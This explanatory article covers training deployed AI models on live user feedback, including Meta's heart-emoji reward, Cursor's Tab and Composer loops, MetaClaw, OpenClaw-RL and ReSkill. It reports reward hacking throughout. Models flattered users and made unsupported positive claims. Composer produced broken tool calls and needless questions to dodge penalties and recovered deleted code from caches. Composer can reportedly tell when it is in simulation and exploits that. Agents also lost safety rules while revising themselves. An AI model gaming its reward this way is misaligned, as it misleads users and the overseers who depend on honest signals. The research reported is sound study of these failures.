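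Meta tried training on approval from real users, using the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from the Meta AI chatbot (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which answers would get one. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the heart score.

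| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The figures for hearts come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. Both trained versions sounded more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. People often leave a heart when saying goodbye, and in a clear case of reward hacking, the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every answer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

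The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues therefore suggest using it with other checks to decide whether to release a new version, but warn that, used alone, it would mostly reward a positive tone. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

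Meta's results support OpenAI's explanation, because giving modest weight to real users' approval changed the model's personality and reduced its helpfulness score. Meta did not test whether the model singled out vulnerable people, so its results don't confirm the more alarming finding from Williams and colleagues.

In other experiments, training made models less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes small Llama models trained for immediate user satisfaction. When the truth was unknown, the share of their answers with an unsupported positive claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the truth was negative, the share that were falsely positive rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues had simulated users talk to a model, then trained it on the conversations. The model became less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased.

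Data from real users suggest that these incentives exist outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that the model most often risked distorting a user's view of reality through inappropriate validation. Conversations flagged for this and related risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. The study did not train a model on those ratings, but doing so would reward some of the conversations a developer should most want to avoid.

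How much feedback favours agreement depends on who gives it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, 8.6 among users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset designed to represent diverse values. Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap on Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, while raters in the third dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

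Ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Removing thumbs-up data from the reward would therefore remove one pressure towards flattery, but would not by itself produce a frank assistant, because the model had probably learned to flatter before anyone rated its answers.

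## Cursor's coding models, updated every few hours

OpenAI trained its April update to GPT-4o partly on ratings that users chose to give, and released it as a single batch. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor of the same name, trains its models using what programmers do with the models' suggestions, and has shipped new versions several times a day.

### A reward for showing nothing

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

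Sometimes no model could predict what the user will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. One solution is to filter suggestions with a separate model. An outside analysis of GitHub Copilot in 2022 found that it used a small model to score each suggestion from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing, so it trained Tab with a reward that also applies when Tab makes no suggestion.

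In Cursor's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model does best by suggesting only when the chance is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the reward would be 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there.

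The user's response supplies the reward directly, so this method doesn't need a reward model, which could go out of date. But the simplified reward treats every accepted suggestion as a success, even if the programmer deletes the code ten minutes later.

### A new Tab checkpoint every two hours

Because the policy gradient needs on-policy data, Cursor deploys a new checkpoint to users after each update and records how they respond. Deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At its average rate, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time, so Cursor has enough new data to discard the old.

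Behdin and colleagues point out that this need comes from Cursor's choice of training method. Importance ratios might have let Cursor learn from somewhat older suggestions, so the short cycle is weak evidence of how often a code-completion model has to change.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. If the 28% is a relative increase and users gave both models the same opportunities, the figures work out like this:

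| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 |
| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 |
| Rejected | 70 | 48.7 |

Users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected 30% fewer. A perfect filter that hid 21 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, all of which users would have rejected, would have raised the acceptance rate by almost 27%. Real filters make mistakes, so the new model's suggestions were probably somewhat better as well as better timed.

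Acceptance is also what the training rewarded, so these figures don't show whether programmers ended up with better code. Cursor also didn't compare the new model with one trained on the same amount of data in a single batch, so it's unclear how much the frequent updates contributed.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's model for longer tasks. A user describes what they want, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. These can imitate a computer quite well, but they are much worse at imitating the person who directs the work. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained how Cursor also trains the model on real users' responses:

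1. The editor records what users do and translates it into signals.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and turns the signals into rewards.
3. The training system calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. The new checkpoint goes through evaluation suites, including Cursor's own CursorBench, which check for significant regressions.
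5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release at most four or five versions a day. Sending the new weights to the servers takes little of that time. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks says the full model is about a terabyte, but the changes from one training step can be about 20 times smaller. The system sends only the changes, usually in under a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load them. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the live loop uses the same technology.

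Cursor trains asynchronously on slightly stale rollouts in simulation, but keeps the data in its live loop fully or almost fully on-policy. Cassano says that this leaves GPUs idle for long periods. Jackson and colleagues explain that the live reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update needs a large batch. They say older data would make training even harder and raise the risk of over-optimisation.

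Part of the noise comes from having only one attempt at each task. In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, comparing them shows that the four failures were worse than the model's usual work. A real user makes a request once, so a failure could mean either that the model did badly or that the task was too hard for it.

Live training also can't produce a good model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad one long enough to give feedback. Cursor first trains the model in simulation to reason and use tools, then uses live training to improve a model it is already willing to ship.

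### The A/B test of Composer 1.5

Cursor reports three improvements from testing live-trained versions of Composer 1.5 behind Auto.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, and it doesn't give starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If users had previously kept 80% of edits and the change is relative, they would now keep about 82%. The drop in latency is the largest of the three changes, but Cursor doesn't say what the model did differently to become faster.

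A model could also raise the share of its edits that survive by attempting only easy ones, which users are more likely to keep. Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point, so this share is hard to interpret without knowing how many edits the model made.

As with Tab, Cursor reports no comparison with a model trained on the same interactions in one batch, so the test can't show that the five-hour schedule caused the gains.

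### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer's live training produced at least two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward.

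Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an attempt with a broken call is discarded and earns nothing. Discarded examples don't change the weights, so training can't have reinforced broken calls directly. More likely, it made ordinary failed attempts less probable, and some of that probability moved to broken calls, the only failures it didn't discourage.

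Cursor doesn't say how it noticed the problem. It fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as negative examples.

The second hack was harder to spot because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but Composer also asked questions to avoid likely penalties.

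Tab's reward is similar, with zero for showing nothing and less than zero for a bad suggestion. For Tab this is intentional. A programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, whereas someone who has asked an agent for a change still needs it. If a kept edit earned 1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, Composer would get more reward by asking whenever the chance of acceptance was below 50%. A penalty of 0.3 for each unnecessary question would lower that threshold to 35%.

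In this simplified version, the model would go back to editing once its edits were good enough. Cursor says a quirk in its real reward function meant the incentive never reversed, so without intervention the editing rate would have fallen steeply. The company noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilised. It hasn't published the old or the new formula.

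### Which hacks users can catch

Jackson and colleagues say that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, so their objections serve as a kind of bug report for each attempted hack.

This argument is convincing for hacks that break something the user needs. An agent might pass a simulated test by writing code that handles only the tested cases, but a user would find out when the program failed on other input. Live training also removes the difference between training and use. Cassano says Composer can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then tries tricks that earn more reward there.

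Cursor's own examples only partly support the claim. Monitoring caught the unnecessary questions, which individual users would have struggled to catch because a single extra question looks reasonable. Only Cursor could see that edits were becoming rarer across all its users.

Users also can't object to faults they don't know about. Suppose an agent adds a login page that works but stores passwords insecurely. The user keeps the edit, so the model is rewarded for it. Someone may discover the problem months later, after hundreds of new checkpoints. Training on user reactions can also teach a model to flatter, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update.

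Jackson and colleagues add, correctly, that if the reward fully captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition. But reward hacking happens because the reward doesn't fully capture this, and both of Composer's hacks exploited such gaps.

Developers can still detect some cheating when they train a model in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes two hacks that the company found with automated monitoring tools. In these training tasks, Cursor had removed a feature from a program and the model had to write it again. In one case, the model reconstructed a deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to recover the interface of a third-party library. A user who had lost the original code might have been happy with either solution. These were hacks only because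 the tasks were meant to teach the model to write the missing code itself, so user approval would have been a poor way to find them.

### Feedback that arrives after the next release

In March 2026 Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects agents to work in the background for longer, with users checking on them only every few hours. Users will respond less often, but each response will be more informative because they will be judging a finished piece of work.

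Feedback on an agent's work can arrive after a five-hour training cycle has ended. Suppose an agent starts a task at 9 am and finishes at 1 pm, and the user looks at the result at 4 pm. Cursor may have replaced that checkpoint at 2 pm. To keep the data on-policy, Cursor would have to wait longer between updates. If it ended each round after five hours and ignored later feedback, it would train mostly on short tasks. ByteDance has a similar problem when a user buys something several days after seeing a recommendation.

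Cursor was trying to shorten its update cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but Cassano says the company will have to lengthen the cycle again as the model takes on longer tasks.

Cursor could in principle still use the late feedback. In the example, it would be one version old, and AReaL lost little accuracy with data up to eight versions old. But the live loop takes very large steps, so consecutive Composer versions may differ much more than consecutive AReaL versions. Cursor hasn't published a test of how much a one-version delay would hurt.

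A long task also makes it harder to identify which action deserves credit or blame. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them is wrong, that error hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor developed a method that corrects individual steps:

1. It finds the point in the rollout where the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist.
2. It inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools.
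3. The model with the hint acts as a teacher, and gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability.
4. Training moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's probabilities, for that turn only.

Denton's experiment with deadline hints used the same general idea. The method can correct a tool error without waiting for the user, but only if something identifies the error. It can't provide the user's opinion of a finished project any sooner. Cursor describes the method as part of Composer 2.5's training run and doesn't say whether the live loop uses it.

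### Keeping old interactions in a replay buffer

Developers with less data have more reason to use each interaction several times. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that stores an agent's rollouts in a replay buffer, a pool of past experience from which training draws at random. One process serves requests and adds scored rollouts to the buffer. At the same time, another trains a small set of additional weights and loads them into the live model. A rollout leaves the buffer after a set number of updates, or sooner if the buffer is full and newer rollouts replace it.

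The team tested the system on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with 100 scenarios. In each one, the model had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as training went on. Against this attacker, the untrained model followed the rules 27.2% of the time.

| Method | Final success rate | Loss on earlier scenarios, in points |
|---|---|---|
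| Examples added to the prompt, no training | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method | 43.9% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 4.2 |

Fallah and colleagues tried REINFORCE++ with rollout age limits of 1, 5, 25 and 50 updates. Results improved as the limit rose to 25, because each rollout contributed to more updates, but training became unstable at 50. Self-distillation, which learns from text feedback as well as the score, still worked with a limit of 50.

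An automatic checker scored every rollout, so the experiment involved no unpredictable users or long waits for feedback. The experiment still shows why Cursor's choice wouldn't suit everyone, because a team with only 100 interactions can't discard them after every update the way a team with millions can.

Robots produce data slowly too. AgiBot's *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of two-armed robots that share one policy and learn from one another's work on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. The longer tasks take three to five minutes. Each robot uploads its successes, failures and any human interventions to a shared buffer. A central system trains on these recordings and data from before deployment, then periodically sends a new policy to the fleet.

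The importance ratio would be hard to use here because AgiBot's policy produces movements through many small refinements, which makes the probability of an action difficult to calculate. The company therefore trains a critic to estimate how well each action will turn out, using a training target much like MuZero's value target. The critic can then assign a low value to a poor grasp at the start of a recording because the tea spilled three minutes later, whichever version of the policy was controlling the robot.

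The critic predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action, which helps when the buffer mixes expert demonstrations with failed attempts. Training then adjusts the policy towards movements the critic rates more highly. AgiBot reports higher success rates than earlier methods, especially on long tasks, and shorter completion times on those tasks. The comparison was with other training methods, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of replay or of frequent updates.

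| System | Supply of data | Use of old data | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Over 400 million requests a day | Collects new data after each update | Policy gradient |
| Composer's live loop | Billions of tokens per cycle | Keeps data fully or almost fully on-policy | Reinforcement learning with very large steps |
| CLaaS | 100 scenarios | Reuses rollouts for up to 25 or 50 updates | Policy gradient or self-distillation |
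| AgiBot's fleet | Robot tasks lasting up to five minutes | Mixes old and new recordings | Learned values for actions |

### Live updates since Composer 2.5

Cursor's later announcements focus more on large training runs than on live updates. The Composer 2.5 announcement describes 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 had, but doesn't mention the five-hour loop. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, doesn't mention it either. It presents a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. That data includes interactions between developers and agents, so Cursor's users also help train models that come out as ordinary releases. The company said it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. It has not announced an end to the five-hour loop, so it is unclear whether the loop is still running.

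The Grok 4.5 announcement also reveals a weakness in CursorBench, one of the tests Cursor had used to decide whether to release new versions of Composer. Cursor had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on the test. The company doesn't know how large the advantage was and has removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

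SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor is training its newer models more for long tasks, which make live feedback slow. It says the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.7 gave more weight to problems that take many hours.

Other developers have taken up parts of the approach. RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, has a guide to training a Tab-style code-completion model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) calls Tab the first successful use of online reinforcement learning to improve a production service, although Lyft had introduced its matching system four years earlier. In robotics, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes sharing policy updates across training fleets of up to 96 robots during deployment.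 Each robot collects data for the same length of time, so a larger fleet gathers more experience before the policy becomes outdated.

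## Skills, judge and weights on separate schedules in MetaClaw and OpenClaw-RL

Cursor's live training changes Composer's weights every few hours. An agent can adapt faster than that if another model rewrites its instructions whenever it fails. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and also trains the agent's weights when it can.

MetaClaw runs on top of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out commands on a user's computer and connects to over 20 messaging services. The agent has two parts that can change, its weights and a library of written skills. MetaClaw can add a skill within seconds of a failure, but may take days to update the weights in response.

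### Quick changes to skills, slow changes to weights

When enough failures have built up, a language model reads up to six of the failed conversations and a list of existing skills, then writes new skills to prevent similar failures. Each skill includes when to use it, steps to follow and a mistake to avoid. One skill is to copy a file before changing it. Before every task, MetaClaw searches its skill library and adds the relevant skills to the prompt, so a new skill can help with the next task.

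To train the weights, MetaClaw collects rollouts, has a judge score them, and adjusts a small set of additional weights on rented servers. Loading the new weights briefly interrupts the assistant, so a scheduler runs training when the user is away: during sleeping hours, during calendar meetings, or after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity. It pauses training when the user returns, and it also waits until there are enough rollouts for a stable update.

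The judge has no schedule, because MetaClaw never retrains it. It could therefore fall behind the policy, as Anthropic's early reward models did.

### A failure that a new skill has already fixed

Suppose the agent overwrites a project file on Monday without making a backup, and the judge gives the rollout a low score. MetaClaw adds a skill that tells the agent to make backups, and on Tuesday the agent makes them. If MetaClaw trains on Monday's rollout that night, it penalises the policy for a failure that the new skill already prevents.

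The penalty can also be too large. Suppose the agent succeeds at 20% of such tasks without the skill and 80% with it, and training compares each result with the average in the buffer. If the buffer holds only old rollouts, the average reward is 0.2, so a failure is 0.2 below average. If half the buffer comes from after the change, the average is 0.5, and the same failure is 0.5 below it. Training then penalizes the policy for the difference that the skill made. Limiting the age of rollouts by weight version would not prevent this, because the weights were the same on both days.

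MetaClaw stamps each rollout with the version of the skill library the agent was using. When version 5 replaces version 4, the system deletes every rollout stamped 4 or lower from the training buffer. The failures that led to the new skill go to the model that writes skills, and the policy never trains on them.

The paper is inconsistent about this rule. Its section on policy training describes a buffer that holds rollouts from several skill versions, each paired with the skills that applied at the time. But its section on version stamps and its pseudocode (Algorithm 1) describe deleting all older rollouts at every skill change, which would leave only rollouts from the current version in the buffer.

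Algorithm 1 also puts only successes in the buffer, but according to the text, every rollout collected after a skill change is eligible. Training on successes alone gives the policy no examples of what to avoid. If the judge gave every success the same score, a method that compares each score with the average would learn nothing, though it could still learn if the scores differed.

Xia and colleagues don't report a run without the deletion, so it's unclear how much harm the old rollouts would do. Training on Monday's rollout might even help by teaching the policy to make backups without an instruction.

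### When the buffer never fills

Deleting old rollouts can stop weight training altogether. Xia and colleagues don't state how many failures trigger a new skill or how many rollouts a weight update needs, but suppose the agent fails one task in seven, five failures trigger a skill change, and an update needs 64 rollouts. The agent then collects about 30 usable rollouts before each skill change empties the buffer. Unless the agent has an unusually long run of successes, the buffer never reaches 64 and the weights never change.

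The team could wait for 11 failures before changing the skills. That would leave time for about 66 usable rollouts, but the agent would repeat its mistakes for longer. With the original threshold of five, weight training would not start until the agent failed fewer than about one task in 14, so the rule delays training most for the agents that fail most often.

MetaClaw could avoid this by keeping rollouts from the last few skill versions, much as AReaL accepts rollouts from the last few weight versions. MetaClaw's weights did change in the experiments, so the settings used there must have avoided the problem somehow.

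### Results with and without weight updates

The team tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. Some were multiple-choice, and others required the agent to produce a file that passed every automatic check. The file tasks in Part I often involved many steps that built on one another. Those in Part II mostly depended on house rules, such as a timestamp format, which the agent had to learn from feedback.

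| Model and system | Part I accuracy | Part I files passed | Part II accuracy | Part II files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2 with skills | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 with skills and weight training | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

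For Kimi-K2.5, skills alone produced about a third of the full system's gain in accuracy. They also produced nearly half of the full system's gain in files passed on Part II, but none of the gain on Part I. According to the paper's text, skills left the Part I file results unchanged for both models, but the paper's figures show a small rise for GPT-5.2.

In one task, the agent had to add a record to a deployment log. A skill supplied the right timestamp format, but Kimi still left out a required field until its weights were trained. This suggests that skills can supply a missing rule, while weight training makes the agent more reliable at following several rules at once.

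Xia and colleagues also claim that the two kinds of update reinforce each other. They didn't test weight training without skills, so the results can't confirm this. They wrote the benchmark themselves and warn that gains of this size may not carry over to real use.

### OpenClaw-RL's four processes

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train the same assistant's weights while people are using it. The system has four processes, and none waits for the others:

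1. Serving answers requests with the current policy.
2. Environments are where the agent acts. For a personal assistant, these are the users' own computers.
3. Judging scores each answer after the user or the computer has reacted to it.
4. Training updates the policy from the scored answers and sends the new weights to the serving process.

The user's next message usually contains a reaction to the previous answer. The judge can score that answer +1 if the user writes "that worked", −1 if the user has to ask again, and 0 if the reaction is unclear. A passing test or an error message provides the same kind of signal.

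Some reactions also show what the agent should have done. If the user complains that the agent should have checked a file first, the judge turns the complaint into a hint. The model with the hint then acts as a teacher for the model without it, as in Denton's and Cursor's work. Hints carry more information than scores do, but many reactions don't contain a usable hint.

A poor hint can make the teacher's answers so different from the model's own that training becomes unstable. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system picks the one that leaves the teacher's most likely words closest to the model's. In tests with a 32-billion-parameter policy, agents adapted to their users after about 12.5 sessions with this method, compared with about 16.1 when the hint was chosen at random.

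In the main experiment, another language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-generated, the assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated these preferences in the first message of a session. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row, and repeated each test five times.

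| Method | Sessions, one model for all three users | Sessions, a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

When users shared a model, training on both signals was faster than either memory system, neither of which changes the weights. It was only about as fast as they were when each user had a separate model. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning one user's preferences helps with the others'. A simpler explanation may be that the system trains after every 16 samples, and three people sharing a model supply those samples faster than one person does.

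The preferences were also easy to detect. For example, the student objected to bold text and numbered lists, and the assistant objected to grading shorter than 100 tokens. The experiment doesn't show how quickly either approach would learn something harder, such as when to interrupt a user.

Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections or malicious instructions could poison the model if the system trains on them directly, and they call for stronger filtering of training data. Poisoning is more serious because users share the model, so one user's feedback changes the answers everyone gets. Wang and colleagues also warn that a personalised model may store private information in its weights, which would make it attractive to attackers.

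### The theory of two timescales

Two parts of a system can learn from each other without chasing each other endlessly if one moves much more slowly. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, proved this for a fast part x and a slow part y that follow

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ[h(xₙ, yₙ) + noise]

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + bₙ[g(xₙ, yₙ) + noise].

Here h and g give the directions in which the two parts move, and aₙ and bₙ are their step sizes. Both step sizes must shrink slowly enough that each part can still move any distance, but fast enough that the noise dies out. The ratio bₙ/aₙ must also approach zero. For example, if aₙ is 1/n^0.6 and bₙ is 1/n, the ratio is about 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.004 after a million.

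Suppose y moves the best value of x by 1 unit per step, and each step of x closes 10% of the remaining gap. The gap settles at 10 units, where the movement and the correction cancel. If y moves the best value by only 0.1 units per step, the gap settles at 1 unit. As y's step size approaches zero relative to x's, the gap disappears, so x behaves as if y were fixed, and y behaves as if x had already settled. Borkar's theorem then guarantees that x and y both converge, provided that x has a single stable resting point for every fixed y, that y would itself settle if x were always at that point, and that neither grows without limit.

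Konda and Tsitsiklis applied the idea to reinforcement learning in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999). Their critic, which estimates how well the policy is doing, learns faster than the policy, so its estimates stay close to correct for the current policy.

MetaClaw has a similar arrangement, with skills as the fast part and weights as the slow part, but Xia and colleagues use the word "timescales" informally and prove no convergence. Deployed systems also break several of the theorem's assumptions:

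- Step sizes have to approach zero, but a system with steps that small could no longer keep up with its users. With constant step sizes, the gap in the example never disappears.
- The fast part has to settle. A language model can keep writing skills indefinitely, and MetaClaw's library only grows.
- The rules of motion, h and g, have to stay the same, while real users bring new kinds of task.
- The noise has to average out to zero. A judge that overrates long answers makes the same error every time.

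The theorem requires the slow part to take small steps, so rare updates don't satisfy it either. MetaClaw's weight updates are infrequent but can be large. In Part II, Kimi passed the checks on 27–36% of its files on days 5 to 8, and on 55–64% on days 9 and 10, a jump that Xia and colleagues attribute to weight training. After a change that large, some existing skills may no longer suit the agent.

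### Testing a new skill while the policy changes

*RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed change to the skills during the policy's own training. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that makes several attempts at the same task and scores each against the group's average. Some attempts in a group use the old skills and others use the new ones. All attempts in a group share the same task and weights, so differences in success reflect the skills and chance.

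An attempt that uses bad skills wastes computation, so ReSkill shifts attempts towards the better version as evidence comes in. It counts each version's successes (α) and failures (β), starting both counts at 1. It uses these counts to estimate the probability that the new version is better, then gives the new version that share of attempts, within limits that keep both versions in use.

The policy keeps changing during the test, so earlier results gradually lose their relevance. After n new attempts with m successes, ReSkill updates the counts to

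α ← wα + m and β ← wβ + (n − m), with w = 1/(1 + n/M),

where M determines how long old results matter. Suppose a version had 8 successes and 2 failures, so α is 9 and β is 3, and its estimated success rate is 75%. It then succeeds in 10 of 20 new attempts. If M is 20, the old counts lose half their weight and the estimate falls to 56%. Without the discount it would be 59%. Every five training steps, ReSkill adopts the new skills if their estimate is higher and otherwise goes back to the old ones.

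The team tested variants of the method on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and on questions that require searching for information. Every variant used a four-billion-parameter policy.

| Method | ALFWorld | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Weight training without skills | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| Adopt every new skill without testing | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| Test, with attempts split equally | 73.2% | 46.0% |
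| Test, without discounting old results | 86.5% | 47.0% |
| Full ReSkill | 89.8% | 47.6% |

On ALFWorld, adding untested skills was worse than having none. Success rose at first, then collapsed partway through training. Testing skills by splitting attempts equally among versions also did slightly worse than having no skills, so testing helped only when it quickly moved attempts away from bad versions. On search questions, the choice between these methods mattered much less.

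ReSkill can also delete skills that the policy no longer needs. MetaClaw has no such step, so a skill stays in its library even after weight training has made it redundant. But ReSkill depends on repeated attempts at the same task, which a live user rarely provides. A deployed assistant would have to compare skills across different users and requests, or test them in simulation.

Replacing the whole model creates a larger mismatch. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) trained separate skill curators for different agents. A curator is a model that adds, revises and deletes skills, and each one worked best with the agent it had trained with. To address this, *EASE* uses a single curator that receives a summary of the agent's recent behaviour, such as how often its actions fail and how well it recovers, and adjusts the skills accordingly. The paper compared different models, so its results don't show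 how much a small weight update to one model would matter.

### Updating the judge as well

Other recent systems retrain the judge along with the policy. Wang and colleagues build on RLAnything (2026), by some of the same researchers, which updates the policy, the reward model and the training environment together. They report that its jointly trained reward model gave better training signals than human labels did. They also cite CURE (2025), which trains a model to write both code and the tests that judge it. OpenClaw-RL adopts RLAnything's way of adding step-by-step scores to the final result, but updates only the policy.

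A team can also revise the criteria without changing the judge's weights. ReSkill applies a list of simple checks to every rollout to find common failures. A language model updates the list as the policy improves, because a check that every rollout passes no longer helps find failures. The checks guide how skills are revised, but the reward still comes from the environment, so a badly chosen check can't directly reward the policy for the wrong behaviour.

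Konda and Tsitsiklis's theory suggests that a judge should learn faster than the policy it scores. DeepMind's online algorithm similarly updates its reward model before its policy in every batch. But the critic in the theory learns from true rewards, and DeepMind's reward model learns from the rater's new choices. Even if it updates quickly, a judge that learns only from its own judgments can share the policy's errors, as self-rewarding models do.

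### Safety lost as agents revise themselves

Self-revision can also undo an agent's safety training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) calls this "misevolution" and studies it in agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflows. The researchers found it even in agents built on the best models available. Some agents became less safe, some exploited their reward after deployment, and some created insecure tools and reused them.

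All of this can happen without an attacker. Suppose a shop's agent records that customers who received refunds left good ratings. The note is true, but an agent that relies on it may start giving refunds that the shop's rules forbid, and the good ratings that follow then confirm the note. Similarly, an agent can keep using an insecure tool as long as it works.

The researchers tried to prevent such changes by adding instructions to the agents' prompts, which had some effect but was far from a complete solution. MetaClaw relies on a similar instruction when it uses a language model to shorten the agent's standing instructions to under 2,000 tokens. The language model is told to preserve the safety prohibitions and not to weaken any rule, but Xia and colleagues don't describe a separate check of the result. Their benchmark measured accuracy and completed tasks, so it wouldn't have revealed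 a loss of safety.

Later work suggests that such rules can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped limits on its behaviour. It also cites AgingBench, a 2026 benchmark that traces the decline of deployed agents to several causes, including confusing similar memories and failing to carry a correction through to everything that depends on it.

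A method that adapts to users faster will also adapt faster to requests that harm other people. In OpenClaw-RL, the agent learned to make a student's AI-written homework look human because the student wanted that. In the shared setting, the same weights also served the teaching assistant who graded the homework and the teacher who commented on it.

### The dispute over frozen weights

Some people think that models don't need weight updates after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes their argument, which he disagrees with, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. They argue that new employees often need six months to become productive, so a model that could keep six months of experience in its context (the text it can read at once) could learn a job without any change to its weights.

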